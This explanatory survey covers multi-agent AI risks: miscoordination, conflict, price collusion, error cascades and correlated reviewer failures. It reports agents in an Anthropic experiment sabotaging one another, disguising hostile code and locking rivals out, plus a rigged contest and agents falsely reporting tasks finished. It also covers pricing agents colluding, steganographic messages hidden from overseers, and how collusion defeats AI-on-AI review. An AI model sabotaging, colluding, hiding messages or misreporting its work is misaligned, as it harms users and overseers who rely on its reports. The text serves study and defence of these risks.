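In two larger experiments by Anthropic, the results depended heavily on whether one agent's work affected another's. In the first, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all had the same instructions and could post to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that worked alone on assigned parts of the code.

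With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, while the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. A coordinated group running Claude Opus 4.8 found 41. The Mythos Preview group found about three times as many flaws per token as the separate agents, but roughly half of its flaws were outside the core directories, where the separate agents had to stay. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says the methods found similar numbers of flaws after accounting for token use, which fits the core code but omits what the group gained by choosing where to look. Both methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so each missed much of what the other found.

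Poor coordination could do little harm in that task, because an agent that overlooks a flaw does not interfere with the other agents' searches. In the second experiment, the agents had to build a text-based fantasy game for the web together. Anthropic tried five Claude models and ran groups of 10 to 80 agents for 12 hours each, with a shared forum and code repository. It measured how many pull requests, or proposed changes, the agents merged into the main version. It also measured code sharing, or how much agents worked on files that others had largely written.

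The two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, opened 876 and 980 pull requests in the runs with 80 agents but merged only a small fraction. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. For both models, the merged share fell steeply as the group grew from 10 agents to 80. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but they did so by having little shared work, with the typical agent keeping almost entirely to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a good deal of shared work. Anthropic also varied the instructions, telling some groups which teams to form and placing others under a single "CEO" agent, but this made little difference.

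All the games were poor, with inscrutable interfaces and speeds that did not suit people. Anthropic attributes this partly to the models' bad taste, which a single agent would presumably share, so the quality of the games is weak evidence about coordination. The fall in the merge rate is better evidence, because the model and the task stayed the same while the number of agents changed.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares one agent with two on 652 tasks based on 12 open-source code libraries. In the two-agent condition, each agent is assigned one feature to add to the same code. The agents work in separate copies and can message each other at any time, but neither sees the other's assignment. Software then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues wrote a joint solution for every group of features to make sure that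 the assignments were compatible. In the other condition, a single agent receives both features.

Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25 per cent of tasks, about half the rate of the same models working alone. Much of the failure disappeared when a single agent did the same total work, a check that the energy experiment lacked. The gap was widest for tasks of medium difficulty, because there is little to get wrong in very easy tasks and single agents also fail at very hard ones.

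Agents that could send each other messages produced fewer merge conflicts than agents that could not, but they completed no more tasks. This is probably because a merge only checks whether two sets of edits fit into the same files. Two agents can agree to edit different lines and still break each other's features, for example if one changes the format of a saved record and the other writes code that expects the old format.

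Khatua and colleagues examined the conversations and found vague messages, repetitive status reports, unanswered questions and warnings that came too late. Agents also broke explicit promises and ignored the places in the code where they had agreed to join their work. Some overwrote a partner's changes, believing everything would merge cleanly. Agents rarely divided up the roles or files or negotiated a plan, but they did in a few successful runs.

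### Whether more capable models will coordinate better

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems improve, although they see a risk in the near term. If agents share a goal and can communicate, one can announce what it will do and the others can adapt. The leader has no reason to lie, and the followers have no reason to deviate. Miscoordination would remain where agents cannot communicate in time, where privacy prevents it, or where communication costs too much. Cost is a practical concern, since Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that multi-agent designs typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks, partly because of the messages between agents.

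Under this argument, agents with a common goal have no motive to break an agreement, but the coding agents in CooperBench broke agreements without a motive. They lost track of what they had promised or misjudged what their partner had done. Hammond and colleagues partly allow for this when they note that agents must recognise what needs coordinating and mean the same actions by the same words.

Results across generations of models are mixed. Mythos 5 was far better than other Claude models at pooling scattered facts, and newer models merged more of their code, which supports the optimistic view. In Cat & Dog, Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall when set to reason briefly, but removed it in 74 per cent of trials when set to reason at length. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in only 6 to 11 per cent of trials, depending on the setting, compared with about 75 per cent for the older GPT-5.2. The small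 model Qwen3-14B played the game well, but the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. With GPT-5 mini, longer reasoning lowered the average score from 3.23 to 0.86, because the model more often imagined a convention and assumed its partner must share it.

Greater capability has therefore removed some coordination failures, but developers still cannot reliably infer how a model will coordinate from how well it works alone. Anthropic likewise concludes that coordination does not naturally emerge from greater intelligence or from aligning individual agents.

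Explicit rules can prevent miscoordination that extra reasoning does not. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short set of principles against taking any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, and added it to the agents' instructions. Four models then played Cat & Dog in all 16 pairings, five games per pairing, and earned the safe 5 points every time. The same principles made agents too cautious in other games. In the ten-round game, Grok 4.1 Fast dropped from 95.8 points to 50 because it kept removing the wall when it could have built a convention. In another game, two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. Grok's failure rate there rose from 14 to 30 per cent as each agent waited for the other to step on first. The method also assumes that separate developers will adopt the same principles, which is itself a coordination problem, although developers can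 discuss it before their agents meet.

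## Conflict and collusion between agents with different goals

Agents that serve different principals can understand each other perfectly and still reach bad outcomes, because their goals differ. Judging how bad an outcome is requires a standard that favours no principal. Hammond and colleagues base their definition of conflict on one such standard, the Pareto frontier, which is the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

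The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose agents A and B, sent by different companies, are copying records from the same public database. Each can pace its requests or flood the server. In each cell of the table, the first number is the benefit to A's company and the second is the benefit to B's.

| | B paces | B floods |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A floods | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

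Agent A gets more by flooding than by pacing its requests, whatever B does. If B paces, A gets 5 by flooding and 3 by pacing. If B floods, A gets 1 by flooding and 0 by pacing. The same holds for B, so both agents flood and each company gets 1.

That is the only outcome in the table off the Pareto frontier, since both companies would prefer 3 each. An outcome on the frontier can still be very unfair. For example, 5, 0 is on the frontier because B can gain only if A gives something up.

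Both agents in the example are perfectly loyal, and neither misread its instructions. Neither company could have done better by correcting its own agent alone. If A's company switched to a more considerate agent while B's kept flooding, A's benefit would fall from 1 to 0. Aligning each agent with its own principal doesn't prevent this harm, because it comes from how two loyal agents interact under these payoffs.

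Agents can sustain cooperation if they are likely enough to meet again. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *p* of another, and that both agents pace their requests until the other floods, then flood in every later round. Pacing earns each agent 3 per round, or 3/(1 − *p*) in total on average. Flooding earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*) in total on average. Pacing is at least as good when *p* is 50 per cent or more. Cooperation is not guaranteed, however, because flooding in every round is also stable.

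Similarity between the agents might help too. Hammond and colleagues discuss an argument, accepted by some decision theorists, that an agent should cooperate with a near-copy of itself. The agent can expect the copy to choose as it does, so either both get 3 or both get 1. Anthropic had its agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate. The agents all settled on the same strategy, but it led them all to defect at the same time, which ruined their scores.

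### Many agents and one resource

When many agents share a resource, each bears only a small part of the damage it does. Suppose an agent that sends an extra batch of requests earns its company 1 but slows the server, which costs every company using the server 0.2, including its own. Its company gains a net 0.8 from the batch, whatever the other agents do. If ten agents from different companies all send an extra batch, each company gains 1 and loses 2. With only four agents, each company would gain 1 and lose 0.8, so the same behaviour would do no net harm.

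Anthropic saw agents flood a real queue in this way. It asked them to manage jobs on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other means of coordinating. They soon set up programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted. Anthropic presents this as an example of similar agents making the same bad choice at once. But the incentive to get ahead in the queue would probably have led dissimilar agents to do the same, though perhaps less abruptly.

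In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark that Hammond and colleagues describe, groups of agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 language models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of runs. Those models are now old, but in the energy-reserve experiment described earlier, 2026 models also overdrew a shared supply when demand was high. Retaliation can speed up the collapse. In earlier work with agents that learn by trial and error, one agent's overuse often led the others to take more.

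Automation can also create a shared-resource problem where none existed. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. People could already do this by telephone, but the tedium discouraged them. If thousands of assistants did it in seconds, restaurants would appear fully booked while their tables sat empty.

### Bargaining, promises and threats

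Private information can stop two agents from reaching a deal that would benefit both principals. Suppose a seller's agent offers a dataset that costs its company nothing to share. The dataset is worth either 40 or 100 to the buyer's company. The buyer's agent knows which, while the seller's agent knows only that the two values are equally likely. The seller's agent names one price, which the buyer's agent can accept or refuse. A price of 40 always produces a sale and earns 40. A price of 100 succeeds half the time and earns 50 on average. The seller's agent therefore asks for 100. If the dataset is worth only 40 to the buyer's company, there is no sale, although any price between 0 and 40 would have left both companies better off.

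The buyer's agent could say that the dataset is worth only 40 to its company. But it would gain by saying the same thing if the true value were 100, so the seller's agent has no reason to believe it. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that the problem also arises under better-designed procedures. Hammond and colleagues summarise the result as showing that efficient trade cannot be guaranteed when buyer and seller do not know how much the other values the good.

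In other cases, agents have all the information they need but cannot make binding promises. The two agents at the database could promise each other to pace their requests, but the promises would not change the payoffs, so flooding would still be the better choice. A penalty of 2.5 for breaking the promise would make pacing the better choice, because flooding would then earn 2.5 against an agent that paces and −1.5 against one that floods, while pacing would still earn 3 and 0. But somebody has to detect the breach and collect the penalty, and two companies that meet on the open internet may have no common authority that can do this.

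Software agents might be able to make credible commitments in ways people cannot, such as by letting a counterpart inspect the code that will make the decision. Hammond and colleagues consider this kind of mutual transparency promising but note that many of the results are still theoretical.

Agents that can make binding commitments can also make more effective threats. Suppose agent A sells agent B a data feed for 2 a day, and the feed is worth 8 a day to B's company. A demands 6 and threatens to cut the feed off. A would lose its income of 2 by carrying out the threat, so B might refuse and expect A to back down. If A first installs a program that cuts the feed automatically unless B pays 6, B is better off paying. But B might have installed a program that rejects every such demand. If neither agent learns of the other's program in time, the feed stops and the companies lose a trade that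 benefited both. Hammond and colleagues note that commitments can be used to make threats or resist them, and they list rigid and mistaken commitments among the dangers.

### Incompatible instructions on one project

Earlier experiments on escalation used war games. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Rivera and others in which language models controlled eight simulated nations. All five models escalated in some form, even from neutral starting conditions and with peaceful options available. However, a war game may make aggression more likely, because the models were trained on many stories about wars.

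In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment based on an ordinary programming job, prompted by something it had seen in real use. Each run used three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. All three were told to rewrite the same Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, but each in a different language. The backend was on a fourth machine, and the agents did not know at first that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 per model.

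Every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents sabotaged one another's work, tried to protect their own, and wrote hostile programs that became more aggressive as the run went on. Some disguised their software as a rival's own or as a harmless system process. In many runs, one agent won by removing the others' access to the machine. In others, all but one gave up.

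The agents' goals were only partly opposed. A single backend can't be wholly converted to three languages, but a backend that rivals keep replacing is of no use to anyone. Installing any of the three languages without a fight would have been better for one principal and no worse for the other two. The same is true of asking a human which language to use, if all three principals would accept the answer. The fighting therefore counts as conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense.

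Individual misalignment was part of the problem here, unlike in the case of the two agents at the database. Anthropic describes the sabotage as misaligned behaviour, and a better-behaved agent would have stopped and asked for help. But a test that gave one agent the same job without a rival would probably have missed this weakness, because there would have been no other agent to sabotage.

With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, which Anthropic defines as an outcome that all three agents accept. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours. Agents that made peace usually recognised that the others were following different orders rather than acting out of malice. Many removed their hostile code, left written apologies and asked for a human to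 step in.

Agents with a high truce rate can still behave badly before the truce. Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before negotiating. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the three languages. The agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and it won. The losing agents then conceded control of the project, which ended the fight but meant abandoning what their own users had asked for. Those users might reasonably object that their agents had no authority to stake the assignment on a contest.

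### How prices rise without a message

People want sellers in a market to compete, so the outcome that counts as a failure in the database example is desirable here. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each pays 10 per unit of fuel and can charge 13 or 14. Every day, 100 drivers buy one unit each from the cheaper station, or split evenly between the two if the prices match.

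If both stations charge 14, each earns 200 a day. If one cuts its price to 13, it earns 300 and the other earns nothing. If both charge 13, each earns 150. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and both stations would rather earn 200 than 150. But the extra money would come from the drivers, who together would pay 100 more each day. Cooperation between the stations at the drivers' expense is collusion.

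The stations can cooperate without communicating. Suppose each uses a program that charges 14 but matches the other station's price if it is lower. A station that cuts to 13 gains 100 in the first period, before its rival responds. After that, both charge 13, and the station earns 50 less per period than if it had never cut. By the end of the third period, it has lost everything it gained. If the rival changes its price once a day, the station stays ahead for up to three days, which might tempt a manager who is short of cash. That shrinks to three minutes if the rival responds within a minute, leaving almost no reason to cut.

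In *Pricing with algorithms*, Lamba and Zhuk (2022) model two sellers who each choose an algorithm that sets their price in response to the competitor's, and who can revise it at random times. With two possible prices and standard assumptions about profit, the only equilibrium outcome is the monopoly price, which a single owner of both businesses would charge. With more possible prices, both sellers still expect to earn more than they would under competition. Lamba and Zhuk observe that ordinary competition law seems not to cover such collusion, because the sellers never communicate directly. Their result assumes that sellers choose their algorithms well, so it shows what rational sellers could sustain rather than what actual software does.

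Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied a real market, German retail petrol, where stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. They measured its effect on margins, the gap between pump prices and regional wholesale prices. In their 2020 working paper, which Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption raised margins by 9 per cent in markets with more than one station and by 28 per cent in markets with exactly two. These estimates are preliminary and may differ from those in the version that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2024, which *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites.

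The working paper also found that in two-station markets, margins rose only where both stations had adopted the software. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, a lone adopter should have gained too, so the increase seems to have come from the way the programs interacted.

Anthropic tested language models for collusion in a pricing game. Three to eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price of 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One agent warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the group had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings, which Anthropic also calls collusion.

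The evidence of collusion is much stronger for the game with the private channel, where the agents wrote down an agreement. Matching prices alone don't show collusion, because fierce competition also brings sellers with equal costs to the same price, close to 10. Anthropic reports that the prices matched but not how far above cost they were, which would distinguish collusion from competition.

### Collusion or independent adaptation

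Sellers can charge the same high price without cooperating. A rise in wholesale costs, for example, would push up both sellers' prices. Learning algorithms can also arrive at high prices by accident, in a less obvious way. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) describes simulations in which pairs of pricing algorithms competed for 250,000 rounds. Most pairs settled close to the competitive price. Only one kind of algorithm, UCB, settled above it, and only when it faced a copy of itself.

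An upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm keeps an optimistic estimate of the profit from each price and charges the price with the highest estimate. Two copies probably end up with high prices because they experiment in step, though the simulations alone do not establish this. If both charge 14 on one day and 13 on another, each earns a profit of 200 at 14 and 150 at 13. Neither ever tries 13 against a rival's 14, which would earn 300. They then charge 14 because they have no data on undercutting, rather than to avoid retaliation.

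Investigators have several ways to separate these explanations. They can calculate the competitive price from costs and demand and compare it with the actual price, which shows whether customers are overpaying but not why. In a simulation, they can force one seller to cut its price and observe how the other responds. If the rival lowers its price for a while and then returns to the high one, it is behaving as if to punish the cut. They can also replace one seller with a different algorithm. If the high price disappears, as it did for UCB, the cause is the pairing rather than either program alone.

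Statistical tests for collusion can be applied without interfering in the market. Hammond and colleagues mention a 2022 proposal by Bonjour and others to measure collusion by how much information one agent's behaviour carries about another's. But two agents can also behave alike without any contact, because of a common cause such as the same training. Nobody can force a seller in a real market to cut its price to see how rivals respond, so the best substitute is often to compare places where one seller uses pricing software with places where both do.

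The distinction matters more to a court or a designer than to a driver, who pays the same price either way. If the programs punish price cuts, a designer can slow their responses or prevent them from reacting to the rival's price. If they only experiment at the same time, it may be enough to make them experiment at different times. Both cases count as multi-agent risks, because the same UCB algorithm priced competitively against other opponents, and testing it against any one of those would have found no problem.

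### Looking for collusion in words and in actions

Agents that collude through language may try to hide it, for example through steganography, which conceals a message inside a harmless-looking one, such as by choosing words according to a secret code. ColludeBench, which Tailor published in 2025, tests whether an auditor can detect such hidden coordination. According to Li and colleagues, it covers 600 runs of four tasks: pricing by two sellers, a sealed-bid auction, peer review, and connections between software services. A combination of statistical tests caught every colluding run and raised no false alarms. In colluding runs, consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, fell from 79.3 to zero.

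Researchers can calculate a detection rate only if they know which runs involved collusion, so a perfect rate measures how well the tests detect the schemes in the benchmark. The tests might still miss a scheme that agents devised themselves. The fall in consumer surplus measures how much damage successful collusion can do, not how often agents attempt it.

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents collude when nobody tells them to. The agents work as a team, and collusion means that some members coordinate to serve a different goal at the team's expense. Their tasks are scheduling meetings, moving patients and supplies between hospital departments, and dividing up software jobs among engineers. In the software task, the team gains points for finished jobs, with more for urgent ones, and loses points when an agent takes a job that does not suit its engineer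 or that a teammate has already claimed.

The researchers measure the damage as regret, the difference between the best possible joint payoff and the one the agents achieve. If the best division of jobs would score 100 points and the agents reach 88, the team's regret is 12. To see who bears the loss, the researchers also calculate each agent's individual regret, which is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. They average individual regret separately for the suspected colluders and for the other agents. If the colluders average 1 and the others average 4, the colluders have an advantage of 3.

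Measuring the colluders' advantage is necessary because some colluders do no visible damage to the team. In the hospital task, the researchers told some agents to benefit their own group while keeping the overall result unchanged. When the group included the agent that controlled supplies, the colluders usually came out ahead, yet the hospital's overall regret stayed at the level of an honest team, so a manager who looked only at how well the hospital ran would have found nothing wrong. Groups without that agent were less successful because they controlled too little.

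Regret also does not depend on what the agents write. As an alternative measure, Nakamura and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.4, read each conversation and rate it from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. They found that such a judge is insufficient alone because what agents write often differs from what they do. A pair of Kimi K2 agents planned to collude but then passed up better options, even when they were allowed to choose first. The researchers call this collusion on paper. A group can also gain at the others' expense while its messages look like normal teamwork. When three people rated a sample of the same conversations, the judge's ranking agreed fairly well with theirs on a simple question about whether collusion had occurred, and less well on questions about manipulation.

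In the main experiment, the researchers gave two ordinary agents, chosen at random, a private channel and did not suggest that they collude. They compared the results with runs of the same tasks without the channel. With the channel, the judge's score rose by an average of 0.51 across 19 models (95 per cent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero or negative.

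The paper also reports that 11 of the 19 models showed a positive change in advantage, which it counts as collusion in actions. This is weak evidence, because about half of the models would show a positive change by chance if the channel had no effect. The researchers acknowledge in their statistical appendix that the private channel reliably produced collusive talk but no reliable gain from actions. When they ran GPT-4.1-mini many more times, they did find a gain in advantage of 2.18, while the judge's score rose by only 0.13. They treat this result as exploratory because they picked that model for already looking suspicious, but it illustrates how a judge could miss collusion in actions.

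When the researchers instructed the pair to maximise its own joint reward, 15 of 19 models gained an advantage, and the judge's score also rose by at least 1 point in 15 of them. Agents can collude when told to, but how often they do so without being told to is still unknown. The private channel also let the pair communicate more, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the extra communication from the effect of secrecy.

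Using regret to catch colluders also has limits. Somebody must know the best possible outcome, which is feasible in a small task with one round of decisions but seldom in a real company. The auditor must also know which agents to suspect. When these conditions aren't met, it may be more practical to audit private messages and check agents' claims against shared records. Both methods significantly reduced collusion in the researchers' trials.

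Collusion could also undermine safety measures that rely on one AI system checking another. When one agent reviews software that another wrote, the review works only if the reviewer is willing to report what it finds. Hammond and colleagues point out that many proposals for supervising advanced AI assume the checking system is independent in this way.

### Whether greater capability makes these harms worse

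The reasons to expect miscoordination to fade as AI improves do not apply to agents with different goals. A more intelligent agent at the database would still flood the server, and a seller's agent that calculated faster would still ask for 100. Greater skill can also make collusion easier, because colluders have to coordinate with each other. Those in Colosseum sometimes failed because they all went for the same job. As agents get better at coordinating, fewer victims will escape harm through such failures.

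Tests of hidden messages fit this expectation. In a 2024 study by Motwani and others, which Hammond and colleagues summarise, one model had to pass a secret to another without alerting an equally capable overseer. GPT-2 could not do it. GPT-3.5 succeeded 18 per cent of the time and GPT-4 26 per cent, although nobody had trained either for the task. All three models are now far behind the frontier.

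There are also reasons to expect improvement. Hammond and colleagues note that AI systems could help settle disputes by searching through more possible agreements, monitoring compliance or acting as mediators. In Colosseum, larger models colluded less in their actions than smaller ones when they had a private channel and no instruction to collude. Larger models may also have had more safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, and the channel's overall effect on actions was uncertain.

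In Anthropic's programming experiment, the most capable models were quick to use force but also the most likely to make peace. Each truce was between copies of the same model, which could probably guess one another's reasoning and recognise a sincere offer. The experiment did not include agents from rival companies, which would have less reason to trust such an offer.

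## Cascading errors, correlated failures and feedback loops

A group of agents can fail even when its members are honest, work for one company and share one goal. A mistake can pass from one agent to the next, many agents can make the same mistake at once, or agents can react to one another until a small disturbance becomes a large one.

Hammond and colleagues use the term "network effects" for behaviour that depends on how agents are connected. A network's nodes can be agents, people or companies, and its weak points can be hard to find by inspecting the nodes and connections separately. In a power grid, for example, the line whose failure is most likely to bring down the whole system might be neither the largest nor the most heavily loaded. Hammond and colleagues expect networks of AI agents to be larger, faster and more densely connected than networks of people, because software is easy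 to copy, acts quickly and can deal with many counterparts at once.

### Errors in a chain

Suppose 20 agents process an insurance claim in turn, and each hand-off has a 2 per cent chance of introducing an error, such as a misread figure. The probability that a claim gets through all 20 hand-offs correctly is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. About a third of claims would therefore contain an error, even though each agent is right 98 per cent of the time. With 35 hand-offs, more than half would.

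The calculation assumes that every hand-off has the same error rate, that errors occur independently, that no agent corrects an earlier mistake and that any mistake spoils the result. The independence assumption matters a great deal, because if the same 2 per cent of claims confuse every agent, the other 98 per cent get through without a mistake.

The same calculation would apply to a single agent that carried out all 20 steps. But hand-offs can make errors harder to catch, because an agent in a chain may receive only a figure, while a single agent can look back at the original claim and at how it arrived at the figure.

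Hammond and colleagues measured how facts disappear along a chain of rewrites. They had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 answered the questions from the new text and GPT-4 marked the answers. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent at the start to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite, roughly as if each rewrite had removed 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers.

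Both models are now obsolete, so the rate of loss is weak evidence about current agents. The score fell whenever a rewrite left out a detail, even if everything that remained was true, and a humorous version for teenagers can reasonably omit some details. A single agent could also have done all eight rewrites. Each rewrite started from the previous version, so a detail that had disappeared was unlikely to return.

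In some chains, such as those that *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models, each agent receives the original request and everything earlier agents wrote. A later agent can then compare a claim with the request, but it may also read the same false claim from four predecessors and treat the repetition as confirmation. The formula 0.98²⁰ doesn't account for either effect.

### Errors in a network

Agents often send their output to several others. Suppose every agent that accepts an error sends it to five agents that have not yet seen it, and each of those accepts it with probability *q*. Each acceptance then leads to 5*q* further acceptances on average. Epidemiologists call the equivalent figure for a disease the reproduction number, or R.

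If *q* is 0.15, R is 0.75. The first agent leads to 0.75 further acceptances on average, those lead to 0.75², and so on. Counting the first agent, the error affects an average of 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 agents. If *q* is 0.25, R is 1.25, and each step adds on average 25 per cent more agents than the one before. The tenth step adds about nine agents on average and the twentieth about 87, so the error can spread without limit.

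Even at 1.25, many errors die out by chance. All five of the first recipients reject the error 24 per cent of the time, and about 55 per cent of errors disappear once later steps are included. A tester who planted an error in such a network three times would have a one in six chance of seeing it disappear every time, and might wrongly conclude that the network was safe.

Adding connections can also push a network over the threshold. With *q* at 0.15, an error that reaches five agents at a time dies out, but if it reached seven, R would be 1.05 and the error could keep spreading. Hammond and colleagues warn that gradual changes in a network's connections can cause sudden changes in its behaviour, known as phase transitions. Connections might multiply because agents are cheaper to deal with than people, or because a developer's update happens to link a vast number of agents.

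This model assumes that recipients decide independently, are equally likely to accept the error and never abandon it, and that there are always five new agents to reach. In a real team of ten, agents receive the same claim repeatedly from the same teammates, and some may correct it.

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models how agents both repeat and correct errors. In each round, an agent that holds an error passes it to a given reader with probability β and drops it with probability δ. A third quantity, ρ, measures how densely the agents are connected, and is the spectral radius of the matrix that records who reads whom. If all *n* agents in a group read one another, ρ is *n* − 1. An error that few agents hold tends to spread if βρ is greater than δ, because new acceptances then outnumber corrections. In a strictly one-way chain, ρ is zero. An error can still reach the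 end of the chain, but it cannot circle back and multiply.

The researchers fitted this model to the spread of errors in groups with four patterns of connection. They estimated β at 0.37 to 0.92, while δ was never above 0.025, so agents hardly ever dropped an error once they had accepted it. In groups where agents broadcast to one another, β was 0.37 and δ was 0.025. At those rates, even two agents that read each other would be at about 15 times the threshold.

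Xie and colleagues tested how far an error would spread in six software frameworks for building teams of agents. They planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the frameworks, every agent repeated the notice or relied on it, even in some teams that had a reviewer or a quality-assurance agent. A reviewer that sees only its teammates' messages may have nothing to check such a notice against.

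Agents have good reason to trust their own instructions, so the experiment probably overstates how far an ordinary mistake would spread. When the researchers inserted a bare false claim through ordinary inputs instead, it corrupted the final result in fewer than 12 per cent of runs for most combinations of framework and task.

The infection rate depended heavily on where the error started. In two frameworks where a supervising agent assigns work to the others, an error planted in the supervisor had an infection rate of 100 per cent. When the error started with a worker, the rate was 10 per cent in one framework and 16 per cent in the other. A worker's error has to get past the supervisor before it can reach any other agent.

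Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time. They cite the number of rounds of erroneous work that had accumulated before a correction, which rose from 1.0 when the correction came at step 2 to 3.9 when it came at step 6. This number reflects how much work there is to redo, so it would rise even if agents accepted late corrections as readily as early ones.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, looked for failures in a less controlled setting. They gave each of six agents its own virtual machine, email account and long-term memory, and connected them to chat servers where they could talk to people and one another. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

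The eleven case studies include unsafe practices that spread between agents and libellous claims that agents shared with each other. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. Such a report could easily start a cascade, because the next agent may see only the report.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often, because the researchers were looking for failures and a single example was enough. Many of the cases, such as disclosing private information to a stranger, need only one agent. People started most of the agents' actions. The agents rarely used the scheduling tools that let them act on their own, and those tools often malfunctioned. Agents that ran unattended would have had more chances to pass errors to one another, but they would also have met fewer people trying to mislead them.

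### Reviewers that fail together

To reduce errors, a company might have three agents each give a yes-or-no verdict on a document, then accept the majority verdict. Suppose each agent is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If the agents err independently, exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, and all three with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, so the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If they always err together, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so three agents are no more accurate than one.

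Shared errors help a chain of agents but hurt a majority vote. A chain succeeds only if every agent is right, so it fails on fewer cases when the agents make their mistakes on the same ones. A majority vote among three agents can tolerate one mistake per case, so it does better when the mistakes are spread across different cases.

Reviewing agents fail together partly because they share a base model, the pre-trained language model on which an agent runs, and so have learned from the same data. If that model has learned a false tax rule, it may apply the rule whether it is told to act as an accountant, an auditor or a lawyer. Gradient Institute's *Gradient Briefs* (2026) points out that adding more agents does not catch a flaw they all share. The institute advises testing agreement between agents before trusting it.

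Copies of one model do not always make the same mistake, because language models generate text with some randomness. Across science questions, software repairs and safety evaluations, Anthropic found that the longer models reason or act, the less consistent their errors become between runs. Copies may therefore check one another more usefully in long tasks than in quick judgements.

Models from different companies can still make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

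Models from the same provider or with the same architecture shared more errors. But a Google model and one from the company Writer also gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. A company that chooses the most accurate model for each of its three reviewers may therefore get reviews that are less independent than it expects.

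Correlated errors can make the majority vote of even a large group of models less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. If 15 models were each right only 70 per cent of the time but erred independently, their majority would be right about 95 per cent of the time.

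Some of this correlation may come from the questions, since a misleading question could lead 15 human lawyers working independently to the same wrong answer. Giving the questions to a panel of lawyers would show how much of the agreement is specific to language models.

Conformity can make reviewers fail together even if they run on unrelated models. Suppose the three reviewers answer in turn, and the second and third each copy the first reviewer's answer half the time. The majority is then wrong 8.2 per cent of the time, so this copying removes most of the benefit of having three reviewers. Hiding the earlier answers would bring the majority's error rate back to 2.8 per cent.

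Copying can be reasonable for each agent and still bad for the group. Suppose two reviewers, each right 90 per cent of the time, have independently said yes, while a third is inclined to say no. The third should say yes, because two independent judgements outweigh its own. But its answer then adds no information, so every later reviewer is in the same position. If the first two reviewers are both wrong, which happens 1 per cent of the time, all the others follow them, even if there are a thousand. Economists call this an information cascade. In contrast, a thousand independent reviewers deciding by majority vote in a secret ballot would almost never be wrong.

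Agents can also make the same choice without influencing one another. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that distinguishes this from what the researchers call herding, in which agents respond to one another. Agents read a shared news feed on a simulated social network, and the researchers vary each item's number of likes and its position in the feed. Agents that flock to the items with the most likes are herding, while those that flock to whatever is at the top might each have made the same choice alone.

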